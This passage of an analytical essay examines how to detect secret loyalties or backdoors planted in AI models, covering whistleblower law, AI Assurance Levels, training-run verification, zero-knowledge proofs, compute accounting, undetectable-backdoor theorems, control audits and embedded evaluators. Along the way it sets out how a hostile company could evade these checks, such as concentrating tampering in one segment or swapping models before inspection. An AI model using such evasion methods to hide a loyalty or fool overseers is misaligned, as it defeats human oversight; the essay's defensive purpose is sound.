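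European protection is broader. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go straight to a public authority, and the directive protects contractors and former employees too. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Since 2 August 2026, these rules have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. But the worker still has to connect the loyalty to a duty under the act, such as the largest developers' duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in San Francisco may also get little practical help from European law if an American employer dismisses them.

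The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, addressed part of this problem. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. That probably suits secret loyalties better, since an employee who discovers one shouldn't have to work out which law it breaks before telling anyone.

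The IAASB's revised auditing standard makes a smaller change. It requires auditors to find out how managers and directors deal with fraud allegations from a company's whistleblower programme, if it has one. The standard covers audits of accounts, so an auditor would have little reason to follow up a complaint about training data unless it affected the company's finances.

### Fewer people to keep quiet

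All these laws protect a person who knows something. Forethought argues that automation will leave fewer such people. Today, a chief executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty needs engineers to prepare the data, run the training and get the model past its tests. Once AI systems can do that work, the executive could instruct them directly, perhaps without any employee finding out.

To see how much this might matter, suppose each accomplice has the same independent chance of exposing the secret in any year. The table shows the chance that the secret lasts three years.

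| Accomplices | 0.2% chance each per year | 2% chance each per year | 10% chance each per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 94% | 55% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 78% | 28% |
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If employees are fairly willing to speak out, automation greatly weakens the protection they provide. If each person had a 10% chance of speaking out per year, a conspiracy of 30 would almost certainly fail, but one person acting alone would probably succeed. If employees hardly ever speak out, there is much less protection to lose.

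The Volkswagen case suggests that an employee's chance of exposing wrongdoing can be very low. Suppose 40 people knew about the emissions-cheating software for nine years. To have even a 50% chance of keeping it secret, each could have had only about a 0.2% chance of exposing it in any year. This is a rough calculation from a single case, which may be unusual. It also treats people's decisions as independent, when each person is more likely to stay quiet if everyone else does. Employees might also be more alarmed by a plan to seize power than by excess emissions. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that having many potential witnesses is much protection on its own, even before automation reduces their number. Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers might make exposure more likely, and would be most useful while companies still employ many people who could notice something.

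Forethought suggests giving AI systems some of the role that employees now play. Developers would train them to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and set them up to alert independent people outside the company if someone asks for help with a coup. But companies also keep versions of their models with few safety restrictions, and a leader could use one of those. The company would have to either require several people's permission to use such a version or not make one. It could also keep separate human teams in charge of different stages of development, even after AI systems can do all the work.

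Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a leader might try to abolish these arrangements, but they think the arrangements would still help. A leader would need other powerful people's consent to remove some of them, and would find it harder to justify dropping measures that barely reduce productivity. They also expect many potential culprits to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were within easy reach but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. Keeping human teams is the measure easiest to oppose on productivity grounds, because the company would be paying people to supervise work that its AI systems could do faster without them.

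## What oversight must do if the whole company is presumed hostile

All the safeguards described so far need at least one honest person inside the company who can refuse an order, keep a copy of a log or call a regulator. An overseer who presumes the whole company is hostile can't count on there being such a person.

Suppose a government department wants to inspect the company's model before using it for tax advice. The company trains one version without the 100 poisoned conversations and another with them. It gives the department the clean version and a complete, accurate provenance record for it, then puts the poisoned version into service. Every hash the department checks will match, and the engineers who worked on the clean version can answer questions truthfully. Volkswagen similarly programmed its cars to lower their emissions when they detected a test.

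The department therefore can't rely on the company's logs, data samples or staff, or assume that the model it tested is the one the public uses. A company might substitute a different model just to save money. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider may serve a smaller model than it advertises, because its customers see only the answers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

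The proposal for AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describes four grades of outside audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, which they can question, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
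| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this and the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | That long-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Entirely new ways of cheating |

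AAL-1 auditors would not notice the switch in the tax example, because they would test whichever model the company gave them. AAL-2 auditors might notice it, because they would check whether the model in service matched a statistical signature of the model they examined. But they would see only part of the training data, and a hostile company would try to influence which part. AAL-3 auditors would see all the data from every training run they knew about. Even so, according to the proposal, a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

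Only AAL-4 fully presumes the company is hostile. Several independently selected teams would have access to the whole organization. They would visit data centres at short notice, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal undeclared computing. The proposal borrows this standard from arms control and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

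The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, assuming significant investment, but called both dates uncertain. Both levels it recommends for now depend on the company being broadly honest.

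### Repeating parts of a training run

The surest way to check which data produced a model would be to train it again. A regulator who did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for cheaper methods. They use the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outside verifier which data produced a set of weights. A procedure based on repeating parts of the run could have five steps:

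1. Before training, the company fixes the data and its order, and gives the verifier a hash of the whole collection.
2. During training, the company saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment of the data and gives the verifier its hash.
3. After training, the verifier picks some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the company hands over the checkpoint from the start of the segment, the data and the settings. The verifier checks the files against the hashes.
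5. The verifier trains the model on that segment and compares the result with the company's next checkpoint.

The company must hand over the hashes before the verifier picks the segments. Otherwise, it could produce genuine checkpoints for just those segments and invent the rest.

Since repeated runs rarely produce identical weights, the verifier divides the distance between the repeated run's weights and the company's checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the repeated run ended 0.2 away from the checkpoint, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts errors of the size that honest repetitions produce.

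A company could also try to invent a training history that ends in the right weights. It might claim that training began from weights close to the final ones, or design fake data to push the weights in the direction it wants. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the company to set the initial weights and the order of the data with random numbers derived from the hash of the dataset. Changing a single example would change both unpredictably, so the company can't adjust the data to fit a history it has already written.

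Another test requires no retraining. A language model does unusually well on text it has just learned from, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the company says that a checkpoint came right after training on a certain segment of data, the verifier can check whether the model does especially well on text from that segment. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computing used for the original training run.

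Most of their experiments used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. The tests exposed a fake history that joined two separate training runs, and another that contained invented intermediate checkpoints. But the memorization test couldn't detect undeclared data, because the verifier didn't know what text to try. In one experiment, they secretly added code, equal to 5% of the data, to a single training segment. The weights moved further than usual during that segment, and retraining confirmed that the declared data didn't explain the result. A company might hide the unusual movement by also leaving out some of the declared data, although a separate test can often reveal missing data.

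### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the company has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments, and the verifier repeats *n* segments chosen at random. Each choice misses the falsified segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the company has falsified 1% of the segments, 100 checks give about a 63% chance of detection and 300 checks give about 95%.

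| Share of segments falsified | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment, the verifier needs to check about 3/*f* randomly chosen segments, where *f* is the fraction falsified. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run. If 1% of a 10,000-segment run is falsified, the verifier needs 300 checks, which means repeating 3% of the training. This makes widespread falsification very risky for the company.

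The formula assumes that repeating a segment always gives the right answer. If 1% of honest segments fail by chance, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, and the verifier will have to repeat those segments again before accusing anyone. Accepting larger errors would reduce false alarms but also make it easier for the company to cheat.

A more serious problem is that the company can concentrate its cheating. If everything it wants to hide fits into one segment out of 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Using smaller segments won't help much if the hidden part still fits into one of them. The chance of detection then equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so a 95% chance requires repeating 95% of the training.

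A hidden objective could be this small, especially if the company adds it late. At 500 conversations per step, training on the tax dataset takes 80 steps, or 0.004% of the 2 million steps in the earlier example of a very large model. The memorization test also appears to get weaker near the end of training, when the model changes more slowly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect small additions of data, inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights.

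The verifier could respond by repeating the entire last stage and sampling only from the earlier ones. Repeating 80 steps would take very little compute. But the last stage may also include long periods of reinforcement learning, which the paper's method doesn't cover because the data doesn't exist before the run begins.

Even a perfect repetition shows only that the declared data produced the weights. If the company declares the 100 poisoned conversations along with the other 39,900, every segment will pass. The verifier must then find the poison by reading the data, which is as hard for an outsider as for an honest company's own reviewers.

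### Checking every update, proofs and secure chips

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tried to make these checks part of training. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the model after every update and immediately repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison the model.

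Those attempts were spread evenly through the training run. If a company tampered with only 80 updates, repeating 1% of updates would have about a 55% chance of catching it, and if it altered only one, the chance would be 1%. The checking software also runs on the trainer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter the software's protected core. That may be reasonable for their main purpose of making scientific papers easier to verify, but it is a much bigger assumption about a wealthy company that wants to deceive a government.

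A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for this assumption. It lets a company prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing private data or weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, often in seconds, but producing it takes a huge amount of computing. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving one step in every thousand would use about as much computing as the whole training run.

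The proof is so slow because it must account for every intermediate number, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of data, which a single chip can handle only because the software works through the model one layer at a time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that training is much harder to prove than answering a question, because training takes far longer and often involves randomness.

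Other proofs take less computation but establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, it proves that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took. Proving the main calculations for one 512-token input took 131 seconds with the largest model. A model with a hidden objective could still pass, because it would probably score well on everything the auditor thought to try.

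Full proofs may be more promising for the short final stages of training that random sampling tends to miss. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would fail if a company swapped in an unapproved training example, skipped an update or changed the settings. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are also optimistic about much larger training runs. However, the published measurements for training that Xia and colleagues collected only go up to 13 billion parameters.

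Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs code without letting the machine's owner read or change it, and signs a statement of what it ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses one to check a small block of training. The environment loads the recorded weights, checks their hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the answers match within a set tolerance.

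An overseer that presumes the whole company is hostile has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design instead. The company has the chips in its own building, so the overseer must also consider that it may try to break into them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposed defence in which a separate processor monitors the AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure and erases its secret keys if someone opens the enclosure. The processor could record how much computing the chip did and which data it used. This defence would probably require new hardware, whereas Choi and colleagues' method works with ordinary chips.

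### Accounting for all the computing power

An overseer can confirm every step of a declared training run without learning that the company trained another model elsewhere. So the overseer also needs to know how many AI chips the company has and what they were used for. It could start with chip manufacturers' sales records and inspections of data centres, then work out how much computing the chips could have done. After subtracting the declared training, experiments and customer use, it would ask the company to explain the remainder.

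For example, a million chips running for 90 days provide 2.16 billion chip-hours. If the company can explain 2.14 billion of them, 20 million, or about 0.9%, are unexplained. Breakdowns and idle time could easily account for that. But if the company had secretly trained a second model of similar size from scratch, the gap would be far larger.

Tampering with a copy of the declared model requires much less computing. If each conversation in the tax dataset is 1,000 tokens long, the whole dataset has 40 million tokens. The model in the earlier example learned from 100 trillion tokens, so training it further on the tax dataset would use about one part in 2.5 million of the original computing. If the overseer's figures were accurate to 0.1%, the company could do this 2,500 times without exceeding the margin of error.

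Even an overseer who both accounts for computing power and repeats random segments could therefore miss a small change to a copy. The overseer may have a better chance of catching it once the company puts the altered copy into service. The overseer could then recompute a random sample of real answers with the approved weights and look for differences.

If the whole company is presumed hostile, the overseer needs a record of the AI's answers that the company couldn't select or alter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching recording devices to a data centre's network and later examining random samples of the recorded traffic on isolated computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all information that enters or leaves the data centre, with a method that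 doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Either system would give the overseer its own interface.

The recorders must also cover the company's internal use of its models. Otherwise, the company could give customers the approved model while using a secretly loyal one for its AI research.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a data centre can answer users' questions in separate compartments but can't train a frontier model that way. An overseer who confirmed the separation could rule out frontier training without seeing any confidential work. This would be very useful for catching a second large training run, but it might miss a brief fine-tuning run that fits inside one compartment.

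None of these systems is ready to cover an entire company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that one way of checking how a data centre uses its models would take one to five years to develop. Simple versions could come sooner, but a robust version covering all model use might need new hardware.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All this effort would be unnecessary if auditors could reliably find a backdoor by examining the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is sometimes impossible. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, without the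 bank finding out.

Their broadest result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A malicious trainer can create a backdoored version that auditors can't distinguish from the original by testing its answers. No efficient algorithm without the trainer's secret key can find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure.

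Another of their results shows that, for two particular training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the complete weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, which researchers have failed to solve efficiently, really are hard.

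But both of those training methods, random Fourier features and training a network with a single hidden layer, produce models far simpler than a modern chatbot. The theorem also covers only backdoors that ordinary inputs practically never activate. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty has to recognize opportunities in everyday use to help its principal, so its behaviour would sometimes differ from that of an honest model. Auditors may still miss the difference, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

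Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The bank could continue training the model to try to disrupt the backdoor, but they proved that some backdoors would survive. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the culprit's changes will be. The most relevant option here is verifying the training itself, using random numbers that the trainer can't choose. Choi and colleagues' rule for deriving the random numbers from the dataset does much of this.

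Kaneko (2026) has since proved, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that a culprit who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. The culprit must teach the model to recognize the trigger from labelled examples. If the model can learn the trigger, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too, by repeating the training. If the trigger is too hard to learn efficiently, the poisoning won't work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument.

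The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples, which may be very hard to get if the trigger is rare. It also doesn't cover a culprit who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. A company that runs its own training can do both, unlike an employee who can only add training data. If an overseer could verify the random numbers and show that nobody had edited the weights, the company would have much the same limits as that employee.

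A method presented at the 2025 STOC conference on theoretical computer science can remove backdoors without finding them, but its guarantees apply to narrow mathematical classes of problems, not to large language models.

### What it costs to presume hostility

To compare computing costs, suppose a training run uses $500 million of computing and takes 90 days. The table applies the published percentages to that run, though nobody knows whether they would hold for a model so much larger than those tested.

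| Check | Extra computing | Cost | Largest model in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' tests, without retraining | 1.3% | $6.5 million | 1 billion parameters |
| Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments | 3% | $15 million | Calculated, not measured |
| Liu and Sharma's continuous checks | Up to 19% | Up to $95 million | 2 billion parameters |
| A zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 1,000 times the original run | About $500 billion | 13 billion parameters, for single fine-tuning steps |

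The auditors' fees are small by comparison. The AAL proposal loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. For a company that can afford such a training run, money is probably not the main obstacle to anything in the table except the full proof.

Delay may matter more. Liu and Sharma's method would add up to 17 days to the 90-day run. Repeating 300 segments would take the company's entire cluster less than three days, but a verifier with a cluster one hundredth the size would need about 270 days. The verifier could borrow the company's machines if it could be sure the company hadn't tampered with them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could instead repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a smaller piece, and the process would repeat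 until the piece was small enough for the verifier to check on its own hardware.

The company also has to reveal valuable secrets. In Choi and colleagues' procedure, the verifier sees training data, weights and code. They suggest running the verification on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and letting only hashes leave the company at other times. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they don't hide the training method, which is often a trade secret.

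Lawfare reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated software that can run checks on private information without exposing it. Each side could inspect the code first to make sure it would reveal only the agreed result. So far, the software has been demonstrated only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Wider access also creates new insiders. If 20 auditors can copy the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, there is about a 2% chance that at least one is. A foreign intelligence service might find an audit firm an especially attractive target, because one recruit could have access to several AI companies. Auditors should therefore be able to read the training data and weights but not change them, and should work on monitored machines. That would make it hard for them to plant a hidden objective, though they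 might still steal a model or learn how to get past the data filters.

It would also be hard to find enough auditors. They need to understand AI training, security and corporate governance, and many of the people who know the most about frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. The AAL proposal would bar shareholders from leading an audit of their own company but let them assist if they disclosed their holdings. An audit firm also shouldn't depend too much on any one client, and a common limit in other industries is 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, this limit would be hard to meet. A firm with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its fees from each. AAL-4 would require several such firms for every company, with no shared staff or tools.

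## Outside checks on a company's internal controls

A company can run its own approvals, logs and monitoring while an outsider tests whether they work. An overseer then doesn't have to either trust the company's records or repeat its AI training. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already applies this arrangement to the accounts of many listed American companies.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley works

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate. Section 404(a) also requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. They can't call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, meaning a gap that could let a serious error through. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to test the controls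 and give a separate opinion. The smallest listed companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from Section 404(b), according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

In an AI version, managers might certify that nobody can add data to a model's training without two valid signatures. An auditor would try to load a harmless unsigned file to see whether the software blocked it. The auditor would then take a sample of the datasets the training system had loaded and trace each one back to its approvals. Starting from the approvals instead would miss any data that nobody had approved.

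If the auditor checks 60 random datasets and finds valid approvals for all of them, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the datasets lack approval. In a collection of 1,000, dozens could still be unapproved, and one may be enough to plant a hidden objective. Accounting auditors can also ignore errors too small to matter to investors. An AI auditor would need a much stricter threshold, because the 100 poisoned conversations in the tax example make up only 0.25% of the dataset.

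### What the audits cost and what they miss

Auditors rarely bill separately for testing controls, so GAO looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption from this testing. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies had paid for early checks. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all listed companies.

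The company's own work usually costs more. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million on internal compliance. Smaller companies pay less in total but more relative to their size. Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, a drug company, told Congress the company had spent $11 million on Section 404(b) so far. The consultancy Protiviti reports that the current leaders of the Securities and Exchange Commission want to exempt more small companies.

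These sums would be minor for a leading AI developer. The first audits of training controls would probably cost more than an accounting audit of similar size, though, because nobody has standard tests for those controls.

The benefits are harder to measure. One study that GAO reviewed looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them and given the other 66% a favourable opinion, which shows that an auditor can approve a company's controls and still miss a serious problem. But the study started with accounts that had failed, so it couldn't measure how often favourable opinions are wrong or count the errors that good controls had prevented. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to Congress that a company's accounts can be false despite strong controls, or accurate despite weak ones.

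The record on deliberate fraud is worse. In another study that GAO cites, auditors had reported a material weakness before the fraud came to light in only 36 of 127 cases (28%). In a survey of fraud examiners, missing controls were the main contributor in 32% of cases, and override of existing controls in 19%. Auditors who test controls can find missing ones fairly easily, but their tests may not reveal that managers override existing ones.

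An audit can also be sound but too narrow. Between 2011 and 2016, employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission, while its auditor, KPMG, approved its controls over financial reporting every year. KPMG later defended its opinions by arguing that the misconduct hadn't undermined those controls. Similarly, an AI auditor hired to check that nobody can steal the weights could correctly give a favourable opinion while someone was poisoning the training data.

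Sarbanes-Oxley also regulates the auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason not to upset its client. The act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, recommends a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It also recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

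### Putting something beyond the leaders' reach

An annual audit gives a dishonest executive months to act and hide the evidence. A company could make this harder by giving outsiders control over a few things the executive would need to change.

For the least demanding outside check, the company's software would send the latest hash in the log's chain to a regulator, audit firm or other outsider every day. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year of daily copies would come to about 12 kilobytes. The hash also reveals nothing useful about the training data.

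If outsiders hold copies of the log's hash, leaders couldn't rewrite the log unnoticed once someone became suspicious, because the altered log would no longer match the copies. The copies don't stop a leader who planned ahead and kept the tampering out of the log, or a company whose staff wrote false entries from the start. Someone could also rewrite entries made since the last copy, so hourly copies would be better than daily ones. Outsiders should compare their copies, because a dishonest company could keep two logs and send different outsiders different hashes.

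An outsider could also be one of the required signers. Requiring the outsider's signature on every dataset would be slow, but the software could require it for a model's release, any exemption from the usual approvals, and changes to the approval software. The chief executive can direct every internal signer but could not direct the outsider. In the earlier calculation, with two signatures required, a malicious executive and two malicious employees together accounted for a 2.7% risk. If an outsider also had to sign every change and rejected half of the malicious ones, that risk would fall to about 1.4%.

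That figure depends on how much the outsider understands. An executive can probably find a convincing reason for an exemption, and an outsider who approves everything adds delay without much protection. The outsider also has to be quick and hard to bribe. The main limit is that the company runs the software that checks the signature. A hostile company could copy the weights to other machines and deploy an unsigned version, so an outside signature restrains a rogue executive much better than it restrains the whole company.

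Surprise inspections would help with that problem. An inspector could choose some servers, compare the models running on them with the approved version, and ask to see the approvals for whatever was training that day. Suppose an inspector makes 12 visits a year on random days. If an executive secretly replaced a model for 30 days, there is about a 64% chance that at least one visit would fall within that period. If the replacement lasted only three days, the chance would be about 9%.

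Unannounced inspections could expose leaders who need a disloyal model to stay in service for a long time, and staff who might hide their activity before a scheduled audit. They do little against tampering that takes an afternoon, unless records of it survive. A hostile company could also delay the inspector while it switched the models back, because it can redirect traffic to another model in minutes, much faster than a factory can hide machinery.

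### Evaluators inside the company

An inspector who visits once a month may not know what normal work looks like. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or longer, with some of the access employees have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in during September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise.

Outside reviewers previously relied more on what a company sent them. When METR (2025) reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, it received redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments but are unlikely to notice a well-prepared lie.

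Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on AI risk.

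Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal obligation to continue the arrangement.

OpenAI announced its own first group on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models for safety problems. Their access is narrower. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and choose which employees Apollo speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If any other employee contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An AI safety researcher pointed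 out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Parts of the programme are also brief. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

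Limits on which employees evaluators may talk to matter a great deal for detecting hidden objectives. If an executive tells an engineer to add odd training data and the engineer refuses, the evaluators need to hear from that engineer, but the executive would have every reason to leave the engineer off the approved list. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

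With good access, embedded evaluators could catch a leader who relies on ordinary-looking orders, because they could see the exemptions and ask the staff about them. They are much less likely to catch a whole company that has agreed on its story and does the tampering on machines the evaluators don't know about.

Outside evaluators could also miss a hidden objective because they were looking for something else. Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the chief executive had ordered that a model be given a secret loyalty, the model would arguably be doing what its developer intended. Evaluators should therefore also test for loyalty to the company and its leaders.

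Outside evaluators may also have more material than they can read. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If evaluators use the company's own model for such work and that model is secretly loyal, it may leave out the evidence they need.

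The companies and evaluators also haven't settled who controls the results. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it only wanted confidential information removed, not approval over the full text.

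Payment and other business ties create a further conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. American rules on auditor independence would generally forbid such a business relationship in an audit of company accounts.

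### Comparing models from several companies

A customer without this access can still compare models from different companies. Banerjee suggests that a government worried about one company's model should buy models from several companies, give them the same work and have them check each other's answers. He expects this to work because one principal is unlikely to have reached every company.

Suppose a foreign ministry asks three models to review the evidence for sanctions, and one of them is secretly loyal to a foreign minister. A single disagreement means little because honest models often disagree, but a consistent pattern is evidence of bias. If one model differs from the other two in 40 cases and favours the minister in 32 of them, a split at least that uneven in the minister's favour would happen by chance only about once in 11,000 times, assuming each difference was equally likely to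 go for or against the minister. The ministry still couldn't tell whether someone had planted the bias or the model had picked it up by accident, but it would know which model to investigate.

This check works against any culprit, including a hostile company, because the customer doesn't rely on the company's records. If each of the three models had an independent 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance that at least two did would be about 0.7%, and those two would probably serve different principals. Agreement between models is weaker evidence against accidental goals, because companies that train their models in similar ways may all produce the same fault.

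The check needn't be expensive. A customer who sent 5% of its work to two additional models at similar prices would increase its bill by about 10%, plus the cost of investigating disagreements. But that sample could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in one rare negotiation, so the customer should always compare answers on the most important decisions.

AI companies have run similar checks on each other. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had tested each other's public models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). They switched off some safeguards for the tests, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. Customers also can't examine the models that a company keeps for its own research. A secret loyalty in one of those models could spread to later models without any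 outsider seeing its answers.

The argument fails if one culprit reaches every company. A foreign intelligence service might have agents in all of them, or poison public web pages that they all use for training. The argument also fails if one company pulls far ahead, because other companies' weaker models may be unable to check its model's work or do the same work themselves. Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not, since he expects AI progress to accelerate. He doubts that competition law is a good remedy when a company is winning on merit. He still recommends the check, but says it is probably not a complete solution.

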